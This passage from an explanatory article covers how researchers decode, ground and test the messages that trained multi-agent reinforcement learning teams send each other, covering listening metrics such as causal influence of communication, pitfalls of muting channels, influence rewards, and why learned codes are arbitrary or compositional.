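# Interpreting the messages that trained multi-agent teams learn to send each other

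## What is a learned communication protocol, and what would it mean to understand one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as the controller of one drone in a swarm. The agents receive a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, and a training algorithm adjusts them to repeat whatever led to high reward. Designers often also give the agents a channel for sending one another messages and let training determine how the agents use it. A learned communication protocol is the resulting mapping from what agents observe to what they send, and from what they receive to what they do.

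Designers used to write the protocol themselves. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives the example of robot soccer, where the players report their position and their proximity to the ball at every time step. Anyone with the specification can read such a message, but a learned protocol comes without one, and its messages are often lists of numbers that mean nothing to an outsider. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes such messages as hard to interpret, verify or reuse with other agents.

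### A scout, a runner and four symbols

In a simple example, two drones work together to reach a target that only one of them can see. The scout sees which of four sectors (north, east, south, west) holds the target, and the runner has to fly there. The scout can send the runner one of four symbols, A, B, C or D, and both drones earn a reward of 1 if the runner goes to the right sector and 0 otherwise. A runner that ignores the symbol and guesses will be right a quarter of the time. After training, the scout sends C for north, A for east, D for south and B for west, and the runner flies to the corresponding sector, so the pair succeeds every time.

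The scout could have assigned symbols to sectors in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and the runner could have responded to the symbols in another 256, for a total of 65,536 combinations. Exactly 24 of these always succeed, one for each way of giving every sector its own symbol, with the runner's responses to match. All 24 earn the same reward. So C indicates north only because this pair happened to learn that code, and a second pair trained from scratch would most likely learn a different one.

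Researchers call this kind of task a referential game. A sender describes a target, and a receiver must pick it out from alternatives. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the signaling game of the philosopher David Lewis. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a version with photographs. The sender sees two pictures, such as a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and emits a single symbol. The receiver sees the same pictures in random order and points at one. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, define such experiments partly by the fact that the symbols start with no prescribed meaning and the agents come to agree on useful meanings.

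In a referential game, success depends only on communication, so a score well above chance proves that the messages work. In a richer task, such as controlling a real swarm, agents may do well without the messages, so researchers have to test whether the receivers use them at all.

### Partial observation and decentralized policies

The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states of the world, the actions available to each agent, the observations each can receive, and three functions. The first gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and every agent's action. The second gives the probability of each observation, and the third gives a single reward for the whole team.

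At each time step, every agent receives its own observation, which usually reveals only part of the state, and then acts. It chooses using a decentralized policy, which maps its own observations and the messages it has received to an action. For the two drones, the state consists of the target's sector, which the scout observes, and the runner's position, which the runner observes.

The shared reward gives the agents a reason to help each other, but they would have nothing to tell each other if every agent could see everything. According to Zaiem and Bennequin, most papers in the area therefore rely on partial observation to give agents an incentive to communicate.

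A team could avoid the problem by sending all its observations to a central controller that picks everyone's action. Wong and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation in large environments and that the controller is a single point of failure. At the other extreme, each agent can learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment, but then the environment keeps changing as they learn. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reports that the most common scheme is centralized training with decentralized execution, which lies between these extremes. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including all the agents' observations and the internals of their neural networks. Once the team is deployed, each agent has only its own observations and whatever arrives over the channel.

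A developer studying the messages in the simulator can log both ends of the channel, replay a situation, and swap one symbol for another as often as needed. An observer who records the radio traffic in the field gets little more than the symbols and the agents' movements.

### Two ways to train a channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) proposed two training methods and compared them on the same tasks. Later work still builds on these methods.

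Reinforced inter-agent learning treats sending a message as another action. At every step, the agent's network estimates how much future reward will follow from each physical action and, separately, from each symbol it could send. The agent usually picks the action and symbol with the highest estimates, but occasionally chooses at random to explore. Training uses the rewards that follow to correct the estimates.

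Sending and interpreting are hard to learn because each depends on the other. If the runner does not yet respond to symbols, the scout earns the same average reward whatever it sends, so nothing favors C over A when the target is in the north. Likewise, the runner gains nothing by responding to symbols that the scout sends at random. The drones have to find a working combination by chance. Two drones with four symbols soon will, but the search grows fast in larger problems. Foerster and colleagues used a riddle in which a warden calls prisoners one at a time, at random, into a room where a light switch is their only way to communicate. All go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has been there. By the formula in their paper, each prisoner in a group of four has 4 to the power of 88,572 possible policies.

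Differentiable inter-agent learning takes advantage of centralized training by replacing the channel with a direct connection during training. The sender's network outputs real numbers, which go straight into the receiver's network. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which computes, for every number inside the network, how the final error would change if that number were slightly larger. These rates of change are called gradients. With a direct connection, the computation continues back through the input of the runner (the receiver) into the network of the scout (the sender).

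Suppose the channel carries two numbers and the target is in the north. The runner flies east, expecting a high reward, and gets 0. The gradient shows which way to shift each number so that the runner would have expected less from flying east, and the algorithm adjusts the scout accordingly. The scout gets a correction for each number in its message, whereas the reward-only method gives it a single score for the whole message.

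After training, the networks can no longer send real numbers, because the task allows only discrete symbols. A number above zero becomes 1 and any other becomes 0, so two bits give four possible symbols. To prepare the networks for this change, the training procedure adds random noise to each number and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise obscures small differences, so the networks learn to produce numbers well above or well below zero. In the switch riddle, the outputs bunched in the middle without noise and split into two groups with it.

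With three prisoners, every variant of both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, the reward-only agents did no better than agents without a channel, unless they all shared one network. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, could send one bit per step, and had to name the other's digit at the end. The gradient method solved this game, but the reward-only method did not.

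### What travels over the channel, and to whom

A discrete message is a choice from a finite set of symbols, like the scout's A to D. A continuous message is a vector, or list of real numbers. Continuous messages are easier to train because gradients pass through them without any special technique. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a vector connecting two networks is equivalent to one more layer inside a single larger network, and effectively gives each agent access to the other's internal state.

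Continuous messages are also harder to study than discrete ones. A researcher can list four symbols in a four-row table but can't list every possible message made of 64 numbers, and two such messages that differ in the third decimal place may or may not lead the receiver to the same action. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) compares the two kinds directly, using agents that exchange messages about physical properties, and reports about the same accuracy for both. However, setting one block of a message to zero affected a single property more selectively when the messages were discrete (a selectivity score of 0.807, against 0.722 for continuous ones). Training collapsed in 5 of 20 runs with continuous messages and in none of 20 with discrete ones. The gap in selectivity is modest, and the continuous messages clearly had some structure too.

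Messages also differ in who receives them. Some systems send messages to a named receiver. In I2C, a method reviewed in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022), each agent decides separately for each peer whether to communicate. Other systems combine messages from several senders. In CommNet, introduced by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, each agent receives the plain average of the vectors that the other agents sent. TarMAC (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) uses attention. Each sender attaches a signature to its vector, and each receiver takes a weighted average that gives the most weight to the vectors with the best-matching signatures.

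Messages are harder to interpret when the receiver blends them. A runner that averages the messages from three scouts receives a vector that no scout sent. Attention weights show how much the runner drew on each scout, but not what the scouts' vectors were about. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) divides a protocol along these lines, into topology (when and with whom agents communicate) and content. A person can know the full topology without knowing any of the content.

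The systems of 2016 to 2019 are now dated. Agents in recent work mostly send vectors of 32-bit floating-point numbers, according to *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025), though some work is moving toward learned discrete messages because real links carry a limited number of bits. The paper's own method sends discrete messages while still letting gradients pass through them. The sender adds random noise to its number and rounds the result to an integer. The receiver converts the integer back and subtracts the same noise, which both sides draw from synchronized random-number generators. This leaves the sender's original number plus some independent noise, so the gradient passes as if no rounding had happened.

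Kapoor and colleagues tried this on a task very close to the scout and runner's. A speaker sees a goal on an 8-by-8 grid, a listener has to walk there, and the speaker is penalized slightly for longer messages. The pair always succeeded. Messages for the most frequent of the six goals, which came up in 51.5 percent of episodes, averaged 0.25 bits, while those for the rarest, at 0.3 percent, averaged 15.98. An eavesdropper could tell from a message's length alone that the goal was a rare one, but not where it was on the grid.

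These results come from simulated channels. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods assume instant, reliable communication with unlimited bandwidth, which real deployments rarely offer. An interpretation of the messages that holds in the simulator may need rechecking when some messages arrive late or damaged.

### Decoding, grounding and checking

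People who want to understand a learned protocol may be after quite different things.

Decoding the protocol means working out, after training, what each message indicates about the sender's observations or intended actions. For the two drones, an analyst would log a few hundred episodes, count how often each symbol goes with each sector, and find that C stands for north, A for east, D for south and B for west. Foerster and colleagues did something similar for the riddle with three prisoners. They used 1,000 sampled episodes to draw up a decision tree in which the position of the switch after the second day indicates whether one or two prisoners have visited the room.

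Grounding a protocol means tying its messages to concepts or words that people already use, usually during training. For example, the designer could add a training signal that favors the word "north" when the target is in the north, so nobody would need a table to decode the messages afterwards. Wittner describes work by Li and colleagues that adds a supervised signal to pull messages toward natural language, so that new agents and even humans can join in without further training. Another approach is to have language models write the messages. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) cites as a practical benefit that a human supervisor can then read the messages without decoding them.

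Checking means testing a claim about messages against behavior. One way is to replace a message with another, regardless of what the sender would have sent, and observe what follows. The other is formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every case in a model of the system. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses formal verification on decision trees that imitate the trained networks and are simple enough for a verification program to analyze. The trees matched the networks' choices 11.6 to 13.2 percentage points more often with discrete messages than with continuous ones, which the experimenters first had to sort into 128 clusters.

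Success at one of these aims does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose the analyst's table decodes every symbol correctly, but the runner has a heat sensor and finds the target without help. The claim that the runner goes where the symbol directs it is then false, because it would still fly north if C were changed to A. Researchers would say that the pair shows positive signaling (the messages are related to what the sender observes) without positive listening (the receiver behaves differently because of the messages).

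An engineer can also check a team's behavior without decoding any of its messages. Suppose the southern sector is closed to traffic and the runner's own map shows the closure. With four symbols and a limited number of runner positions, the engineer can try every combination of symbol and position and establish that the runner never enters the closed sector, without knowing what C stands for.

Failures of grounding are harder to notice, because the messages look readable. A scout might send the word "north" when it sees the target in the north, but also when it has lost sight of the target, because the target was most often in the north during training and "north" is therefore the best guess. An operator who reads "north" would believe that the scout has seen something. An analyst would find the second meaning by treating the word as an unknown symbol and counting the situations in which the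 scout sends it.

A swarm's operator can use all of these kinds of understanding, at different times. After an accident, the operator needs to decode the logged symbols to find out whether the scout reported the wrong sector or the runner mishandled a correct report. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a paper on teams of searching agents, prefers hand-designed protocols because they are interpretable and reproducible when failures need diagnosing, though it leaves learned protocols to later work. During a mission, a lookup table is slow, and grounded messages let the operator follow along or take over from a scout whose camera has failed. Before the mission, the operator wants to know what the runner will do in situations that have not yet come up, including when it receives a garbled or forged symbol. That requires a check, and if the drones carry weapons, military rules bear on what the operator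 has to establish beforehand.

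## How can one tell whether the messages are used at all?

An analyst who logs only what the scout sees and sends cannot tell whether the runner depends on the scout or uses its own heat sensor.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, defined positive signaling and positive listening separately. A sender shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. A receiver shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than a vector of zeros would. Both definitions are very loose, as Lowe and colleagues concede, and most agents with a communication channel will meet them to some degree.

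*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) made the second definition stricter by counting how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action. An obedient runner scores 3 out of 3, because each of the other symbols would have sent it elsewhere. A runner that treats A, B and D alike but responds differently to C scores only 1 when it receives A.

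### Three ways to put a number on it

The usual measures build on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In bits, learning which of four equally likely sectors holds the target is worth 2. For a message m and an action a, the formula is

I = Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ],

where p(a, m) is the probability that the two occur together and the sum runs over all combinations.

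Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to measure instantaneous coordination, where m is one agent's message and a is the other agent's next action. They also introduced speaker consistency, which compares an agent's message with its own action. Lowe and colleagues compute speaker consistency with the same formula, while the original measure is a normalized score between 0 and 1. An analyst can compute both from a log by counting how often each message and action occur together.

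The third measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), requires an intervention. The analyst stops a game just before the receiver acts, feeds it each possible message in turn, and records its action probabilities each time. For that one game,

CIC = Σ p(m) · p(a | m) · log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

where p(a | m) is the probability of action a when the analyst supplies message m, and p(a) is the average of these probabilities over all the messages. The analyst then averages the result over many games. This is the one-step version, which covers only the receiver's next action. Effects that build up over many steps or come from several senders need more elaborate interventions.

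The formula's result depends on the weights p(m). Lowe and colleagues weight each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that game. If a scout always sends C for north, C gets a weight of 1 and the other symbols get 0, so the formula returns 0 even for an obedient runner. The calculations below weight all four symbols equally.

### Three runners

We can pair the scout from before, which sends C for north, with three different runners. The scout only sends messages, so the signaling measure uses the sector the scout sees in place of its action.

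The first runner obeys the messages. Each sector comes up a quarter of the time and always comes with its own symbol, so each matching pair has a probability of 1/4, and its log term is log₂ [(1/4) / (1/4 × 1/4)] = 2. Signaling is therefore 2 bits, the most that four symbols can carry. Instantaneous coordination is also 2 bits, by the same calculation. When the analyst freezes an episode and tries all four symbols, the runner heads for a different sector each time, so CIC is also 2 bits.

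The second runner has the heat sensor and ignores the channel. The scout hasn't changed, so signaling is still 2 bits. In a frozen episode with the target in the north, the runner flies north whichever message the analyst feeds it. Every p(a | m) therefore equals p(a), which makes every logarithm 0 and CIC 0.

The third runner has to land 0, 1, 2 or 3 sectors clockwise from the target. This offset changes at random from one episode to the next, and only the runner knows it. The runner works out the target's sector from the symbol and adds the offset. Over many episodes, the symbol C precedes flights in all four directions equally often, so symbols and flights are unrelated in the log. Within any one episode, though, the four symbols lead to four different sectors, and CIC is 2 bits. The analyst has to keep the offset fixed while changing the symbol, because a new offset for every trial would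 hide the effect again.

| Runner | Signaling | Instantaneous coordination | CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the symbol | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Sees the target, ignores the symbol | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Adds a private offset to the symbol | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Lowe and colleagues use a case like the third runner to show that instantaneous coordination can miss listening. Their summary table lists a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, but the second runner is a counterexample. Its flights match the symbols perfectly because both follow the target.

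The same objection applies to *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which measured listening in a predator-prey game by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it had received. Such a classifier would correctly predict every action of the runner, even though the runner ignores the messages it receives.

### Signals that nobody used

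Lowe and colleagues found agents of this kind when they had two agents play matrix games, in which each agent picks one of a few actions and has a payoff table listing its reward for every combination of actions. The agents' interests overlapped only partly. Both could see both payoff tables, and each sent one symbol, in turn, before they acted simultaneously. The games came in three sizes, with 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent and 4, 6 or 10 symbols.

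When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. They settled on a single action or, where their interests were strictly opposed, cycled between actions. The experimenters then drew new payoffs every round to give each agent more reason to be unsure of the other's next move. With this change, the agents appeared to communicate. In the smallest games, speaker consistency was 0.187, against 0.001 for random messages. A second measure, of how consistently one symbol goes with one concept, was 0.408 against 0.137. A plot of the policies showed one agent clearly announcing its next action.

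The other agent hardly reacted to the messages. In 89.3 percent of the two-action games, CIC was within 2 percent of its minimum, the value it takes when changing the message has no effect. The share was 97.9 percent with four actions and 99.9 percent with eight.

The reported floors for these CIC values are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of the numbers of symbols (4, 6 and 10). The algorithm as printed would give a floor of zero, as it does for the second runner, and the paper's appendix doesn't explain the difference. The cause may be an extra division by the number of symbols, which would add exactly this much to every value, but that is a guess. If the offset is constant, the average CIC in the two-action games was 0.022 above the floor. The maximum possible effect with two actions is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, so the messages had about 3 percent of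 that effect.

In the second test, which doesn't involve CIC, the experimenters trained new agents with the channel scrambled throughout, so that each agent received a random symbol in place of the one the other had sent. Nothing an agent sent could affect the other agent or the reward, yet speaker consistency was about the same.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
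| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

*Speaker consistency in the random-payoff games, in natural-logarithm units.*

Rewards barely moved either. In the two-action games the agents averaged 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

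The last two rows of the table suggest the cause. Each agent's network had shared layers that fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. To pick the right action, the shared layers have to group situations by what the agent is about to do. The message output receives those layers' output, so it tends to produce different symbols for different groups, even if its weights are random and untrained. When a separate network produced the messages, the consistency nearly vanished.

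The receivers didn't use this accidental information. Lowe and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict an agent's action with and without its message, and leaving the message out made little difference because the payoff tables, which both agents could see, were already enough to predict the action.

The experimenters repeated the result with a different training algorithm and a memory of the previous five rounds, where speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks. They conjecture that spurious signaling could appear wherever actions and messages share layers, which is a common design, but they do not claim that it will appear often. These are tiny games in which neither agent needed to be told anything, unlike a runner that can't see the target. The finding gives most reason to be suspicious of messages in teams whose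 members can work out the same information for themselves.

### Why silence is a poor test

One test is to switch the channel off and see whether the team performs worse. Researchers usually do this by replacing every message with zeros. Lowe and colleagues warn against replacing messages with zeros, because neural networks can fail on any input unlike those they were trained on, whether or not that input carried information.

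Suppose the second runner's network receives each symbol as four numbers, a single 1 and three 0s, and any symbol adds 5 to some internal sum. During training, the network has learned to subtract that 5. All four symbols then have the same effect, so the runner isn't using the messages. Muting the channel changes the input to four zeros, which the network never received in training. Nothing adds the 5, but the network still subtracts it, and the runner may fly to the wrong sector. Its success rate drops, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that it had been relying on the scout.

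This network also shows why inspecting the weights on the message inputs isn't enough. If the weights are all zero, the messages can't have any effect, but large weights don't establish that they do, because the weights may cancel out. In the matrix games, the weights on messages that agents mostly ignored were similar in size to those on the payoffs.

Swapping C for A partly avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, because the runner has already met both symbols. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), which trains agents to find paths without colliding, makes this kind of replacement by permuting whole messages among the agents, so that every receiver still gets a properly formed message with the wrong content. The paper also points out that such a test on a finished system measures what the trained agents rely on. A team trained without that part of the message might have learned to manage.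 Some unfamiliarity can remain even with real messages, since a symbol for north may never have arrived with a heat reading from the south.

*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports replacing its agents' messages with zeros and, separately, with random values. Performance fell significantly in both cases, which is better evidence that the agents use the messages than a drop with zeros alone.

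Muting can also produce a difference too small to interpret. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) tested two agents on a 6-by-6 grid that both could see in full. The agents succeeded in 89.4 percent of episodes with their learned messages and 88.6 percent with every message set to 0. The average number of steps rose from 4.39 to 4.43. The paper presents this as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. Unfamiliar input is less of a concern here because the agents normally sent 0 as one of their two symbols. But at these success rates, a gap of 0.8 percentage points would reach two standard errors only with about 12,000 episodes per condition.

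Muting also lumps together the effect of receiving any message and the effect of what the message contains. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) separated the two for language models that pass each other internal numbers instead of text. On 100 mathematics questions, giving the receiver the sender's message lowered its accuracy by 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. A message the sender had produced for a different question lowered it by 6.17 points. The right content therefore improved accuracy by 5.17 points over the wrong content, but receiving a message of this kind did harm. These effects nearly cancelled, so muting alone would make the channel look nearly useless. With a larger model and 60 questions, both effects changed sign.

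### What a gain in reward can show

Lowe and colleagues recommend a different comparison, between a team trained from scratch with a channel and another trained from scratch without one. Neither team then meets unfamiliar input. If the team with the channel earns more reward, they argue, it must be getting something through the channel.

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) applied this test to two games and measured listening by the gain in reward. In one game, a channel trained by reward alone changed the average reward by −0.030, with an uncertainty of 0.155. When the agents also learned to send messages from which their observations could be reconstructed, the gain was 0.807.

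Lazaridou and Baroni are more skeptical about performance comparisons, because the extra network capacity a channel adds may help an agent learn even if it never uses the channel to communicate. Training aids attached to the messages can have a similar effect. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that learned to describe their observations in language did better at the task even when they could not send anything. A team with a scrambled channel is a fairer baseline than one with no channel, because it has the same networks and training aids and lacks only the information in the messages.

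A gain over a team whose messages are scrambled is strong evidence that the messages matter, but it doesn't show what they mean. Lazaridou and Baroni cite studies in which agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a conversation, whatever symbols they sent. Reward would rise in such a case, but an analyst who decoded the symbols would miss the information the agents were passing.

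It is also ambiguous when a channel doesn't increase reward. The team with the channel may depend on it, while a team without one reaches the same reward through a fixed convention, such as always searching the northern sector first.

### Paying agents to be influential

If researchers can measure influence, they can also reward agents for having it. Jaques and colleagues did this in two games where selfish agents collect apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agent gives up time to clean a river. In *Harvest*, the agents can exhaust a shared stock of apples. In both games, everyone would gain from cooperation, but each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others.

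At every step, the training algorithm compares a receiver's action probabilities after the symbol it got with its average action probabilities over the symbols the sender might have sent. The sender earns a bonus for the difference, summed over all receivers. For the obedient runner and four equally likely symbols, C raises the probability of flying north from 1/4 to 1, for a bonus of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Averaged over the symbols, this bonus equals one-step CIC.

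Agents whose messages earned the influence bonus learned faster than agents trained on apples alone, and collected more as a group for most of training. In *Cleanup*, the best setting trained the message output only on influence.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence of this sort must be informative, because a receiver's actions are trained only on the apples it collects itself, so it has no reason to attend to a useless message. They report that agents who were influenced more also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest* over 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. The correlation fits the argument but doesn't establish it, since settings that train agents well in general might raise both influence and reward. The researchers also caution that their argument may not hold for agents that meet only once. Their own agents met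 repeatedly, so an unreliable sender would have lost its influence over time.

The influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10 percent of time steps. Symbols and actions were highly coordinated at those moments, but this did not show up in averages over whole episodes. An auditor who samples only a few minutes of a mission could easily miss the messages that influenced other agents.

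An earlier experiment in the same paper had no message channel. One agent, rewarded for influencing others through its movements, moved only when it was going after an apple. A second agent that could not see the apple could infer from the movement that one had appeared. Swapping messages in a team like this would not reveal the communication, because the agents communicate by how they move.

Later training methods adopted the idea, with mixed results. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) directly rewards a receiver for acting differently with a message than with zeros. To avoid the flaw in muting, it also trains the network to predict, from zeros, what the agent does when it has the message, so that silence becomes a familiar input. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) found that removing its influence objective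 slowed learning and lowered final performance in some cases. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), removing the influence component changed the average reward on a simulated hospital task from −48.3 to −49.8. Each figure had a spread of more than 5, so the component may have contributed nothing.

Training agents to score well on a measure also makes it less useful as a test. Lowe and colleagues expect that agents could exploit any of these measures, and they advise checking several.

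### Have listening tests become routine?

Judging by recent papers on trained teams, researchers have not been testing whether the messages are used. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found that work on measuring what messages mean focuses on whether similar meanings get similar messages and whether the agents can handle new cases. Both questions concern the structure of the code, and a sender can have a structured code even if no agent listens.

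Papers on new training methods mostly report reward. *HiComm* (2026) trains each variant of its system separately, as Lowe and colleagues advise, and compares them by reward and by the number of attempted and successful attacks in a simulated contest. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) compares reward with and without a channel and plots the messages from one successful episode, but the plot is evidence only about signaling.

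The older terms are still in use, but their meanings have changed. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports positive listening as a gain in reward and illustrates it with one episode, in which an agent that cannot see turns toward the prey just after a teammate broadcasts. It also reports "speaker consistency", but defines this as the similarity between messages that accompany the same type of event. A sender that always transmitted the same vector would get a perfect score under that definition, but 0 on the original measure.

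Some experimenters state exactly what their tests cover. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) cuts the communication channel while agents choose their actions but leaves it open during the part of training that takes place inside a learned simulation. The paper explains that this comparison shows whether a policy optimized with communication still works without it, and that training the simulation without communication was not tested.

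*MUTE* (2026) provides indirect evidence about how much of the communication matters. It retrains teams to send less, and reports nearly optimal play in a standard set of StarCraft battles after removing 80 to 90 percent of the communication. Because the agents could adapt during retraining, the original receivers may well have been using some of the removed messages. Still, an analyst trying to decode all of the original messages would have spent most of the effort on ones the team could learn to do without.

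The most careful recent tests concern language models. *Draft-KV* (2026) compares accuracy with the right message, with one produced for another question, and with none. Zhang and Emu report positive signaling, positive listening and CIC, along with two measures of whether the content improves the answers. They also reviewed seven earlier methods for passing internal numbers between models. By their assessment, three had partly tested the effect of altering the message itself, and none had tested it fully. Zhang and Emu call for such comparisons to become a standard part of evaluation. Seven years earlier, Lowe and colleagues had recommended that researchers always use CIC to measure the effect of communication.

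## Why do agents settle on codes that people cannot read?

The scout and the runner could have used any of 24 codes with equal success. This follows from a symmetry that has nothing to do with sectors or drones. Take any trained pair of agents and any permutation π of their symbols. Wherever the sender would have sent m, let it send π(m) instead, and let the receiver reverse the permutation before it responds. If s is the sender's rule, r the receiver's rule and o the sender's observation, the receiver now does

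r(π⁻¹(π(s(o)))) = r(s(o)),

which is what it did before. Every action stays the same, so every reward does too.

Four symbols can be matched to four meanings in 4! = 24 ways, and eight symbols to eight meanings in 8! = 40,320 ways. If a designer labeled the drones' symbols N, E, S and W, only one of the 24 codes would match the labels, and training on reward alone would be no more likely to produce that code than any other. With continuous messages there are infinitely many equivalent codes, because the sender can rotate, stretch or otherwise transform its vector in any invertible way, as long as the receiver's network can undo the change.

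Agents from different training runs therefore tend to misunderstand each other. Suppose an engineer pairs the scout from one team with the runner from another, and each team learned one of the 24 codes at random. On average the two codes agree on one sector out of four, so the new pair succeeds 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing. In 9 of the 24 cases the codes agree on no sectors, and the pair always fails. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) found that separately trained senders had learned very different codes, and that agents communicated much less successfully with new partners than with training partners. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) still gives this symmetry as the reason independently trained populations can't understand each other's symbols. Its own agents draw sketches instead, and it credits larger populations with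 making the sketches understandable to unfamiliar partners.

The argument depends on the symbols being interchangeable in both the task and the channel. Suppose that sending A carries no penalty, that B, C and D carry progressively larger ones, and that the target is most often in the north, then the east, the south and the west. The best code now gives A to north, B to east, C to south and D to west, and the other 23 earn less. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) uses message penalties and unequal frequencies to let independently trained agents coordinate on their first attempt. An analyst who knew the penalties and frequencies could work out the drones' code before intercepting any messages, but not if every message carried the same penalty.

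### Codes built from parts

An arbitrary code is easy to decode if it has only four symbols. Larger codes are manageable if they are compositional, which means that a message's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Suppose there are 64 kinds of object that differ in color, shape and style, with four values for each. An analyst of a compositional code has to work out 12 symbol meanings. If each kind has its own unrelated message, the analyst has to work out 64 meanings, and knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest.

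Few of the codes that would work are compositional. For 16 objects with two attributes of four values each, and messages of two symbols from an alphabet of four, there are 16! (about 21 trillion) ways to give every object its own message. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of these codes, or about one in 18 billion, are compositional, with one position for each attribute and one symbol for each value. All of the codes earn the same reward. Training doesn't pick codes at random, so this ratio isn't the probability that agents will learn a compositional one. But *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) also considers it unlikely that a compositional language would emerge by chance.

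Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for the conditions under which agents do develop a natural language. In their game, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, and a questioner must find out two of its three attributes, such as color and style. The agents exchange single symbols for two rounds, then the questioner names the two values. The researchers varied the number of symbols and the answerer's memory, and tested the agents on objects kept out of training.

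| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round 1 | Correct, familiar objects | Correct, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When the agents had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified the whole object with an arbitrary pair of symbols. A filled red triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1, so the agents had no agreed pair for a new object.

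In the second setting, the agents developed a non-compositional code even though they had exactly one question symbol per attribute and one answer symbol per value. The questioner encoded its whole task in its first symbol (X for style and shape, Y for color and shape, Z for color and style), which made its second symbol redundant. The answerer then used its two symbols jointly to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values. A symbol's meaning therefore depended on the question and the round.

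The agents' symbols acquired stable meanings only after Kottur and colleagues limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that it couldn't tell the first question from the second. The questioner then used X to ask for the color, Y for the shape and Z for the style, and the answer 1 to a color question always meant blue.

The test on new objects was small. A fifth of 64 objects is about 13, and six tasks for each makes 78 dialogues. That total fits the reported percentages exactly, with 20, 30 and 58 dialogues correct for the three teams. The gap between 30 and 58 is still large. All three teams had perfect scores in training, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed any difference between their codes.

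### Measuring structure

Researchers often measure compositionality by topographic similarity, which is the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are, over all pairs of objects. The difference between two messages is usually the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Here are two codes for the same four objects:

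| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | AC | AC |
| Red circle | AD | BD |
| Blue square | BC | BC |
| Blue circle | BD | AD |

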